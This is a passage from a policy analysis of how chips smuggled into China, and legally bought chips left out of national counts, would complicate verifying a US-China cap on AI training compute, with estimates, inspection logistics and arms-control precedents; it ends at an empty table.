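Smuggling grew from 2024 to 2025, but extending that trend would be a mistake, because the fivefold markup on B300 servers suggests that supply has fallen well short of demand this year. Most of the chips from earlier years are presumably still running. Some will have failed, and smuggled chips are harder to repair because Nvidia won't service them. ChinaTalk doesn't subtract failed chips from its totals.

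### Smuggled chips on file, legal chips off it

A chip counts as recorded if the central government could find it in a national count, whether or not bringing it into China broke American law. The table gives an example of each combination of legal and recorded status.

| | In a count the central government could use | In no such count |
|---|---|---|
| **Smuggled** | An H100 server whose importer declared it honestly and whose owner reported it in the 2025 national survey | A B300 server that entered under a false description and runs in a small, unregistered site |
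| **Legal** | H200s that Tencent bought with the planning agency's approval | A800s that a university laboratory bought in 2023 and never reported |

Customs declarations, tax invoices and university procurement notices make chips easier to find, but a chip is missing from the national count until someone adds it.

A national count could miss legal chips as well as smuggled ones. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers legally acquired about 198,000 A100s before October 2022 and another 121,000 A800s over the following year. Together they have the computing power of about 100,000 H100s. Some went to big cloud companies, which have to register their data centers, but a laboratory with a few dozen of them would fall far below the registration threshold.

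The size of the unrecorded stock depends on four quantities:

U = aS + bL

U is the unrecorded stock of chips, S is the smuggled stock, and L is the legal stock, including Chinese-made chips. The shares of S and L that no national count includes are a and b, respectively. Epoch AI's figures imply a legal stock of about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Nobody has measured a or b, so the shares below are invented.

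| Case | Smuggled stock | Share unrecorded | Legal stock | Share unrecorded | Unrecorded stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 20% | 1.3 million | 2% | 84,000 |
| Middle | 660,000 | 50% | 1.3 million | 5% | 395,000 |
| High | 1.6 million | 90% | 1.3 million | 15% | 1,635,000 |

Most of the unrecorded chips in each case are smuggled. In the middle case, however, there are about twice as many legal chips as smuggled ones, so if another 10% of the legal chips were unrecorded, the unrecorded total would rise by 130,000, compared with 66,000 for another 10% of the smuggled chips.

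The official national total, equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025, provides a rough check. If that figure is accurate, the unrecorded stock is China's actual stock minus 1.6 million. Adding the legal stock to each of the three totals for smuggled chips gives about 1.6, 2.0 and 2.9 million, so the unrecorded stock would be roughly zero, 400,000 or 1.3 million.

This makes the high case in the table look too high, because it would leave fewer than 1.3 million H100-equivalents on record, well below what officials already count. Officials may be overcounting, though, since local governments like to report large totals.

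The middle figures agree mostly because the invented shares happen to fit. The calculation also treats the legal stock as known, but ChinaTalk's 90% range for Chinese-made chips alone runs from 560,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The gap between those two figures is larger than the entire unrecorded stock in the middle case.

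## Whether tolerated smuggling would weaken a Chinese promise to cap compute

How much the uncounted chips would weaken a Chinese promise depends mostly on how strict the promise is. The draft treaty's limit on training is so low that no large country's list of chips could be complete enough to rule out a breach. Some other proposed limits are so high that breaking them would take about half of all the smuggled chips in China. Past tolerance of smuggling would do the most harm to a promise with a limit between these extremes.

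### Where the talks stand

China and the United States have agreed to warn each other about AI accidents, but they have not agreed to limit computing power. Trump and Xi's September 2026 summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Both governments said afterward that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). A few days earlier, Lim and Kok had named mistrust as an obstacle (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

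The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says the dialogue is also meant for exchanging methods of testing models. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) says the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to Bessent, the US Treasury secretary (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, a Reuters story). Bessent also said that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which suggests he was not preparing the ground for mutual limits. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote that neither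 side had explained how the military understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but the issue they still have to settle there is tariffs.

None of this requires a chip count, since a government can report an accident without saying how many accelerators it has. But a cap could still come quickly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Cuban missile crisis and the September 11 attacks each led to deep and fairly fast cooperation, even between rivals. After a comparable AI scare, Beijing might have to declare its chips using whatever records it had at the time.

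### How a missing count would undermine a declaration

Officials in Beijing would have to sign a statement of China's chip holdings based on incomplete surveys. If inspectors then found a room full of unlisted H100s, China would be in breach of its promise, even if no one in the central government had known about them. A cautious government might therefore refuse to sign. It could also overstate its holdings to be safe, but inspectors would then ask to see chips that don't exist.

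Washington's problem would be to interpret what inspectors found. Suppose they come across 1,000 undeclared H100s. This could be an honest omission or part of a secret reserve. Say Washington had previously put the chance that Beijing was cheating at 20%, and thought that inspectors would find at least one such room 95% of the time if it was. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

If Beijing had kept good records for years, an honest declaration would seldom leave out a room that large, and inspectors might find an undeclared one 10% of the time. Finding one would then raise the probability that Beijing was cheating from 20% to about 70%. If Beijing had never counted the smuggled chips, inspectors might find such a room 90% of the time even after an honest declaration, so finding one would raise that probability only to 21%.

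Inspectors could do their job well and still learn almost nothing about China's intentions, while a government that did want a secret reserve could blame smugglers for each site they found. This is probably the worst effect of tolerating the trade. But that excuse would be much less believable for 50,000 chips than for 1,000, and less believable in the third year of an agreement than in the third month.

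The chips' owners would have their own reason to keep quiet, because the US penalizes knowingly using smuggled servers. A Chinese company that has a foreign subsidiary, or hopes to buy licensed chips later, has a lot to lose by admitting it has smuggled ones. Beijing can promise not to punish the company, but it can't promise that the US Justice Department won't, so a Chinese amnesty alone would not reassure many owners.

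Beijing could try to protect owners by giving Washington only totals. But the draft treaty relies on inspections, and an inspector who visits an address will soon find out whose machines are there.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe a more general version of this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Before a state limits its weapons, it wants to see enough of its rival's to know that the rival is complying. But what the rival reveals can also help an enemy attack or coerce it. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring reassures one side without endangering the other, and Coe and Vaynman argue that often no such level exists. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had some reason to fear monitoring, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi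 security services.

A national total of chips reveals little but is hard to check. A list of addresses is much easier to check, but Washington could also use it to decide whom to sanction, which networks to hack and, in a war, which buildings to bomb. Smuggling makes this trade-off worse. Outsiders would start with more doubts, so Beijing would have to show them more, and much of it would be incriminating. If the chips were all licensed H200s, Washington would already know who had bought them.

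### What other governments could check for themselves

Serious plans for verifying an AI agreement don't rely only on a country's own records. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose starting with self-reports, then having inspectors visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centers, partly because several small sites can train a model together. They acknowledge that their approach depends on preventing smuggling. Smuggling has already left several hundred thousand chips in China out of supply-chain records.

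Baker and colleagues put more weight on having several independent ways to catch a violator. They treat ruling out hidden data centers, and large scattered collections of chips, as a task separate from checking the declared ones. States could eventually use six kinds of evidence:

- security features built into chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
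- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each method could in principle provide meaningful evidence on its own. The hardware methods still need a lot of research, while the three that rely on people could start much sooner. It is unclear how well those three would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

This approach suits China's smuggled chips better, since it doesn't require tracking every chip from the factory. But inspectors can't attach a sensor to a server they haven't found. In the first months of an agreement, they would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find smuggled chips.

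Anyone looking for smuggled chips would have some advantages. A secret government project can limit itself to carefully chosen staff, but a smuggled server in Shenzhen has passed through brokers, drivers, warehouse owners and technicians, most of whom owe the final buyer no loyalty. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, ranks whistleblowers first among ways to find covert projects and suggests offering them and their families asylum. As a model for rewards, Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

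American sales records are another source. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect much of the rest to be traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for worldwide. That is a weak check on China, because the central estimate of all the chips smuggled there is less than a million. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for the largest sites.

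American records could be more useful for testing a Chinese declaration. Suppose investigators know the serial numbers of 5,000 chips that ended up in China, and don't tell Beijing which ones they know. If 4,000 of those chips appear in the declaration, it probably includes about 80% of the smuggled chips. With a smuggled stock of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 130,000 would be missing. If 4,950 appear, the declaration would be about 99% complete, with about 6,600 missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in the next catch.

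The test would probably make the declaration look more complete than it is. The chips that investigators know about may belong to careless owners, or to big companies that would have declared them anyway. Beijing could also make a special effort to find the chips mentioned in public indictments. Serial numbers are what owners least want American prosecutors to see, so a neutral body would probably have to compare the lists.

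### What satellites can't see

Data centers need a lot of power and cooling, so a large one is difficult to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling equipment usually found on much larger buildings, and a row of cooling towers on a small building stands out in a satellite image. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

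A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of Joshua Clymer's software for spotting data centers in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four is a very small sample, and they note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Still, the Guizhou data center described earlier, with roughly 5,600 Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled, would draw perhaps 6 or 7 megawatts. A satellite search might well miss it, although its owner had no known reason to disguise the building.

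Small data centers are also hard to identify from electricity records. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, few enough to inspect each one. But it has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power. Foreign governments would also need Chinese utilities to hand over their records.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state makes a real effort to do so, other countries can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They say that concealment needs more study. Past treaties have dealt with concealment partly by law. Scher notes that US agreements with Moscow, from SALT I to New START, let each side watch the other with its own satellites and other technical means, and forbade interfering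 with them. A compute agreement could do the same, so that disguising a data center would itself be a violation.

Tolerated smuggling would leave different evidence from deliberate concealment. Private buyers have scattered chips across many sites, some too small to notice in overhead images, but they have little reason to disguise their cooling towers. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would almost certainly need the state's help. Smuggling would make such a cluster easier to supply, because American sales records list a front company in Malaysia instead of the site.

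But Beijing could also build a reserve from Chinese-made chips. Outsiders know only roughly how many of these exist, so Washington would have doubted a Chinese declaration even without any smuggling. Tolerating smuggling adds to that doubt rather than creating it, which supports the view that its effect is modest.

### What 100,000 hidden chips could do

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s, at the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out, would contain about 15% of the central estimate of the smuggled stock. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and training might use 40% of that speed. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster could perform

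100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

That is about 300 times the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. The cluster would pass the limit in seven hours, and in the full 90 days it could train DeepSeek-R1 more than 70 times. (Earlier examples used the chip's faster 8-bit speed, so these figures are more conservative.)

The same cluster is much less threatening under a looser cap. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with a hard limit on training. One is the draft treaty, and another, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets the limit at 10^25 operations. The other two set it at 10^27: *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table adds 10^26 for comparison. Its last two columns show how many hidden H100s could reach each limit in 90 days, and that number as a share of the 660,000 H100-equivalents in the central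 estimate.

| Limit on one training run | Proposed by | Time for 100,000 H100s to reach it | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Share of the smuggled stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 7 hours | 320 | 0.05% |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 3 days | 3,200 | 0.5% |
| 10^26 | none of the four | 29 days | 32,000 | 5% |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 289 days | 320,000 | 49% |

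If the agreement capped compute at 10^24 FLOP, a violator would need only 40 eight-chip servers, or 320 chips, to exceed it. Even if Beijing had kept excellent records and missed 1% of a national stock of 2 million H100-equivalents, the missing 20,000 would be about 60 times what a violator needs. Past tolerance of smuggling makes this problem worse, but good records wouldn't have solved it. The agreement would have to rely on catching violators and making researchers unwilling to help them.

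The draft treaty also restricts research, and those restrictions are even harder to check by counting chips. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than one ordinary server (fewer than eight H100-equivalents) to develop.

The missing count matters much less with a limit of 10^27. To break that limit quickly, a violator would need 320,000 H100s drawing around 320 megawatts. That would mean gathering most of China's unrecorded stock, which is about 400,000 H100-equivalents in the middle estimate. It is hard to imagine this going unnoticed.

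The number of chips missing from Beijing's list matters most for a limit near 10^26 FLOP. Nobody could reach that limit in 90 days with 20,000 unlisted H100-equivalents, but 400,000 would be enough for twelve violations at once. Satellites can find sites of roughly the size needed if nobody disguises them, so outside checks would help, but there would be far more sites to find.

A violator willing to train for a year would need only about a quarter of the chips in the table, so 80,000 H100s could reach even 10^27. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large run, which is why they would monitor even fairly small data centers. Limits may also have to come down, because better training methods let developers get the same abilities from less computation. A cap that starts at 10^27 could later fall to a level where the uncounted chips matter more,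 although by then many of them would be old or broken.

Some proposals also limit the speed of a single cluster. *A Narrow Path* sets the maximum at 10^19 operations a second and *Keep the Future Human* at 10^20, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Those are the ends of the range of sizes in which Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site. The effect on a cap on national holdings depends on the size of the omission relative to the cap. If China could hold 2 million H100-equivalents, 100,000 hidden ones would put it at most 5% over.

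### Late declarations in South Africa, North Korea and Syria

Governments have made late or incomplete declarations in arms control before, with very different results.

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, took them apart and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That autumn it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of its nuclear material without mentioning the bombs. Inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to calculate how much enriched uranium it could have made. At first the figures didn't match the declared stock, and explaining the difference took many months. In September 1992 the agency reported no evidence that the list was incomplete.

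President F. W. de Klerk revealed the bombs in March 1993. The agency sent inspectors back with weapons specialists, and by that September it had accepted South Africa's account. The government had destroyed many of its weapons documents, but the main doubts lasted only about two years because it cooperated and still had the production records. The agency took until around 2010 to give its broadest assurance, that no undeclared nuclear material or activity remained in the country.

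In May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on one occasion in 1990. But radioactive traces that IAEA inspectors wiped from surfaces at the plant indicated that it had done so at least three times. American satellite images also showed two apparent waste sites that North Korea hadn't declared. When the agency demanded access, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

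Outsiders quickly discovered that North Korea's 1992 plutonium declaration was false, but they never learned whether grams or kilograms were missing. The last inspectors left in 2009, and doubts about the declaration have now lasted 34 years.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It left out some chemicals and some research and production sites. A team from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found gaps by taking samples, interviewing officials and comparing documents, and Syria repeatedly amended its declaration. Syrian forces used sarin in 2017, although the OPCW had already confirmed that the entire declared stock had been destroyed. When the Assad government fell in December 2024, the team still had 19 unresolved issues. The next year, the OPCW said that more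 than 100 other sites might have been involved in the program.

Any member of the convention could have demanded a short-notice inspection anywhere in Syria, and Syria would have had no right to refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever demanded such an inspection, in Syria or elsewhere. A compute agreement could allow the same inspections, but governments might be just as reluctant to request them.

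People who think past tolerance would do lasting damage can point to North Korea and Syria. Those who think outside checks would make up for it can reply that outsiders found important omissions in both countries. Both points are fair, but detecting an omission was much easier than establishing its size. South Africa, which wanted inspectors to succeed, is the only one of the three countries where the size was established reasonably fast.

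Smuggled chips are harder to account for than nuclear weapons material in some ways and easier in others. All the highly enriched uranium for South Africa's bombs came from one state plant with its own logs, while smuggled chips reached China through many brokers. Inspectors can also wipe a surface in a nuclear plant and learn what the plant did years ago, but they would learn very little from an empty room where 1,000 H100s used to run. On the other hand, Nvidia made the chips and knows how many it sold, while no foreign company had a sales record of North Korea's plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium can also sit unnoticed in a vault for decades and still make a bomb. A large cluster of chips is useful only when it is drawing megawatts, and it will be out of date within several years, so doubts about an old stock of chips should fade much sooner.

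At least some senior officials in South Africa, North Korea and Syria also knew about the things their governments left out. Beijing may know less about its smuggled chips. Unlike those governments, it might have to declare the property of hundreds of private owners whom it had never asked what they held.

Iraq may be a closer precedent for a government with bad records. In 1991 it secretly destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons without keeping proper records. It then spent twelve years trying to convince inspectors that the weapons were gone, with little success, partly because it had lied to them before. By 2003 its denials were largely true, but the United States invaded anyway. China would be in a much stronger position than Iraq, and it could show inspectors the chips it knew about. But it would also have to convince them that there weren't any more, with few documents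 to support that claim.

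## How quickly China could count the hardware

If Beijing ordered a count, it could probably list most of the accelerators in large data centers within a few weeks. Small sites would take months, and inspectors would never find some of them. An inspector needs only minutes to check a server, so most of the work would be finding the servers and keeping the list accurate as owners sell, repair and scrap them.

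### Deadlines in the draft treaty

The most detailed plan for such a count is an appendix to the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. It sets a deadline for each size of cluster, starting with the largest, and rates eleven ways to find the clusters. The table shows the methods it rates "very useful" for a government counting hardware in its own country.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations | Deadline for listing it | Methods rated very useful |
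|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Compulsory reporting, inspections, interviews, buy-outs, stings, watching the black market |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Compulsory reporting, buy-outs, stings, watching the black market |
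| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

Each deadline falls just before a cluster of that size could break the limit. The timetable therefore gives when a government would need to finish, but nobody has shown that one could meet these deadlines. The timetable also assumes that governments will be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect.

Scher and colleagues expect the first few days to cover most chips, because a small number of huge facilities hold most of the world's AI computing power. Smuggled chips are probably more scattered. Epoch AI cites one vendor who said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A buyer with one such batch of H100s wouldn't have to be on the list until day 100.

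### A duty to declare, with an amnesty

The first step is a law requiring anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents to report the type, number, serial numbers and address of their chips. Big companies would report quickly, as would most owners with nothing to hide. The law would miss owners who think reporting their chips is more dangerous than not reporting them.

An amnesty would have to cover false customs entries, unpaid import taxes and any breach of the regulators' orders not to buy Nvidia chips. Chinese customs already has a limited version. Under a notice that took effect in October 2023, an importer that reported its own tax-related mistake within six months generally escaped a penalty. The notice was meant for mistakes, so an amnesty for smuggled servers would need to go much further. It would also need strict secrecy, because Beijing can't shield anyone from prosecution in the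 United States.

A company whose ten B300 servers entered China under a false label would owe 13% value-added tax if it declared them, or about $715,000 at the factory price. It might also fear that the declaration would leak and cost it foreign business. Using invented figures, a 5% chance of losing $20 million adds an expected cost of $1 million. If the company hides the servers and inspectors find them, it loses equipment worth $30 million at the prices sellers were asking in early December. Declaring is therefore cheaper if the chance of getting caught is above about 6%. If the chance of a leak is 50%, that threshold rises to about 36%. An amnesty needs both a credible threat of inspection and a registry that owners trust not to leak.

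Pardoning brokers may be even more useful than pardoning owners. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites a report that a single set of shipments, arranged through Chinese companies, moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is about half of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. If the report is right, officials could find more chips through one network's order books than through thousands of site visits.

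New Zealand's gun amnesty shows that declarations alone can't establish a total. After the Christchurch shootings in 2019, the government banned most semi-automatic weapons and paid owners to hand them in. It collected or modified about 61,000. But most of these guns had never been registered, and estimates of how many existed ran from about 55,000 to 240,000, so the scheme may have covered nearly all of them or only a quarter.

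### Matching the files

Officials could next compare the declarations with records that others made for other purposes, starting with customs entries and tax invoices. Searching for "Nvidia" would miss servers imported under false names, but price is harder to disguise. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) calculates that servers shipped from Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost. A trader can falsify the price too, but then the invoice won't match the money that a Chinese bank sent abroad.

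Cloud operators' inventories would be more useful, because they describe machines that are running now. Operators record the types of chip they allocate and the hours customers use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this kind of monitoring as possible today. But these records don't cover servers that companies run for themselves.

Lenders have records as well. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald describes, the banned Nvidia servers that Moonshot AI rents belong to a drone distributor, which bought them from a firm owned by an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. An official looking for expensive servers pledged as collateral might have found the whole chain, even though a search for AI companies would not have started with a liquor seller.

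Public tenders also identify universities and state institutes, many with very few chips. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a contract that included four A100s for CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, which publishes estimates of China's computing power. Four A100s equal about 1.3 H100-equivalents, so CAICT wouldn't have to declare them under the draft treaty. A laboratory would need about 51 A100s to pass the declaration threshold.

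The draft treaty's plan relies on makers' sales records for the larger clusters, but those records are much less useful for smuggled chips because they end at a front company in Malaysia or Thailand. Chinese records start later in the chain, and the same machine can appear in them several times. A server that passes through three middlemen leaves three invoices, a customs entry and perhaps a loan agreement. Unless those papers give serial numbers, officials have to match them by date, price and quantity, and they will sometimes make mistakes.

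### Following the electricity

AI servers often draw a lot of power day and night, while most offices and shops use much less after closing time. Grid companies could look for customers with a steady load and no obvious reason for it.

Screening customers by their power use would produce a lot of false alarms. In a hypothetical city, 50,000 customers draw at least 30 kilowatts and 200 of them have AI servers. A screen that flags 90% of the AI sites and 2% of the others would send inspectors to 180 AI sites and 996 other sites, such as cold stores and factories. Inspectors would make about 6.5 visits for each AI site they found and still miss 20. These error rates are made up because, as Ansari notes, nobody has published false-alarm rates for detecting AI training by its power use.

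Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic. They rate power monitoring as only somewhat useful to a government counting chips within its own borders, even for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and don't consider it useful for smaller ones. For small sites they prefer interviews, undercover purchases and payments to owners who bring their chips in. A technician who installed the servers can supply an address that investigators could only guess at from electricity data.

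### Inspectors and serial numbers

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe inspections step by step. They have American export controls in mind, but Chinese inspectors could follow the same procedure:

1. The operator sends in its inventory, with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the papers showing when the equipment arrived.
2. Inspectors visit the site, choose a random sample of chips and compare their serial numbers with the inventory.
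3. They check that the machines work and look for signs that someone has tampered with the labels.
4. They photograph the equipment and file a report on anything that doesn't match.

Serial-number stickers are easy to forge. A stronger check is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. This works for the H100 and later Nvidia chips but not for the A100. Chinese officials may also dislike relying on an American company's certificates.

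Inspectors can test the list by checking a random sample of its entries. If they check 300 and find every machine in its place, they can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the entries are false. One team could do this in a few days if the servers were close together. But the inspectors would learn nothing about servers missing from the list.

### Fifty teams and 58,000 servers

Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips would fill about 58,000 servers at eight chips each. If 50 teams each checked 100 servers a day, they would finish in about 12 days. The count would take about 5 days at the low end of Epoch AI's 90% range (211,000 chips) and 27 days at the high end (1.09 million).

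With four people to a team, the count takes 200 inspectors. That is ten times the number of export control officers the United States expects to have abroad by the end of 2026, according to *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), but the Chinese state could easily supply 200 people.

A team can check 100 servers a day only if the servers are in a few large halls. At small sites, inspectors spend most of the day travelling and waiting for someone with a key. The next table is based on the assumptions that a small site has four servers, that a team can visit two such sites a day, and that inspectors already have every address.

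| Share of smuggled servers at small sites | Number of small sites | Days for 50 teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 12 |
| 5% | 730 | 18 |
| 20% | 2,900 | 38 |
| 50% | 7,300 | 79 |

Without the addresses, the same 50 teams would need about 200 days instead of 38, if 20% of the servers were at small sites and inspectors had to make an average of 6.5 visits to find each one.

Civilian inspectors can't enter military sites, so adding more teams wouldn't help there. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, could order its own count, and the civilian ledger could include only the total. If the military held 5% of the smuggled stock, it would have about 33,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what a violator would need to complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. A ledger that left out the military could be 95% complete for smuggled chips and still miss enough for a serious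 breach.

A full ledger also has to include legal chips. Epoch AI estimates that the H20s China had imported by April 2025 have the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. Since an H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak speed, this comes to nearly 1.5 million chips. They would fill about 183,000 servers, more than three times as many as the smuggled chips would fill, and checking them all would take another 37 days. Inspectors would do better to check a sample of the H20s and spend their time on faster chips.

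### Resale, repair and scrapping

The list starts going out of date as soon as inspectors leave. If owners sell one in ten of the 58,000 servers each year, the registry has to process about 16 sales a day, which is easy. But if sellers don't report half of these sales, about 2,900 entries will be wrong after a year.

Scher and Thiergart think a government could set up a registry of chip owners and locations in less than a year and update it at each sale. A sensible rule would keep the seller responsible for a server until the buyer confirms that it has arrived, as some countries do with cars. Scher and Thiergart also note that lost chips are hard to find because they look like any other computer equipment from a distance.

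Repairs change which chips are in which servers. At one American supercomputing center, operators replaced about 0.45% of their A100s and H100s a year, according to a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite. At that rate, owners of the smuggled chips would replace about 2,100 a year. The true number is probably much higher, since one repair business in Shenzhen told Reuters in 2025 that it was fixing up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month, or 6,000 a year, though some of those were presumably legal imports. Repairers should have to record the serial number of each chip that comes in and goes out. Those records would also help with the first count, since owners of smuggled chips can't send them to Nvidia for repair.

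An owner could easily explain a missing chip by claiming to have scrapped it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site. An owner who claimed to have thrown a chip away would then have to explain why it hadn't sold the chip to the government.

Chips could also report their own location. A network of servers at known places can send a message to a chip and time the reply to estimate how far away it is. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method works only once a chip is installed and connected, and Scher and colleagues point out that an owner can refuse the software update. Beijing would also need help from Nvidia, which China's internet regulator has summoned over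 possible tracking functions in the H20.

### Bitcoin miners who came back

China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining is the best test of whether it can find scattered computers that use a lot of power. That May, a State Council committee called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and provinces began closing mines. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from about 44% in May to zero in July, then rose to about 22% by September.

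The Cambridge researchers estimated miners' locations from the internet addresses of those who used certain mining pools. They thought that many Chinese miners had never stopped and had hidden behind foreign addresses until they felt safer. So the July figure of zero was probably wrong, and a government that relied on it would have wrongly concluded that mining had ended. Officials in Jiangsu province later traced miners' internet addresses and reported that about a fifth belonged to public bodies such as government offices and universities.

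A chip count should go better than the ban on cryptocurrency mining, because owners could keep using their machines, whereas miners had to hide or close. But Chinese miners still accounted for around a fifth of the world's mining in January 2022, even though top leaders strongly backed the ban and miners' electricity use gave officials a clear signal to follow.

### The order to remove foreign chips

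In autumn 2025, Chinese regulators told state-funded data centers that were less than 30% complete to remove all foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025), a Reuters story in The Jakarta Post. This order could have produced an inventory. It covered the H20 as well as the H200 and B200, which American rules then barred from China. Regulators would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

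Most Chinese data centers have had some state money, so a nationwide order could affect many of them. Two sources described the order, but they didn't name the regulators and couldn't say whether it applied nationwide. Neither is reported to have mentioned an inventory. To apply the order, officials would need to know how far along each project was and which chips it had. That would give them a list of unfinished data centers, but they would have no reason to include the finished ones, where most of the chips were running.

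The order may even have made a later count harder. A data center that has to remove its B200s will want to sell them, and the obvious buyers are on the gray market. Unless someone recorded the serial numbers and the new owners, chips that were in a known building in October could have been hard to locate by late December.

### Russia's unmeasured uranium

The Soviet Union protected its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium with guards and fences but never measured all of it. Plants kept accounts mainly to show that they had met their production plans, and some managers held back unrecorded material in case they fell short in a later month. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, carried home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. He took it in small amounts that the institute counted as normal losses. Police found the uranium by luck, after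 arresting him with some neighbors who had stolen batteries.

From the mid-1990s, a US program paid for scales, seals, computers and better security at Russian nuclear sites. By February 2001, it had installed full or partial systems for 192 of about 603 tonnes of nuclear material, according to the US Congress's audit office. Its managers then expected to finish in 2020, at a cost of $2.2 billion. Later agreements sped up the work, but most of the cooperation ended in 2014.

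Chips should be far quicker to count than plutonium, which can stick to the inside of a pipe and takes special instruments to measure. Each chip is a single object with a number on it. The managers' hidden reserves are a more worrying parallel, because a data center that loses money whenever a server fails has a good reason to keep a few spare servers off the list, even if nobody there knows about a compute cap.

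### What the existing records would save

How long the count takes also depends on which explanation of Beijing's conduct is right. The following estimate uses the case with 20% of smuggled servers at small sites. It assumes that officials know all the large sites under every explanation, and that existing files give correct addresses for none, 90% or 60% of the small ones, depending on the explanation. It also assumes that inspectors make an average of 6.5 visits to find each of the remaining sites. These shares are guesses.

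| What Beijing has | Small sites with a known address | Days for 50 teams | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
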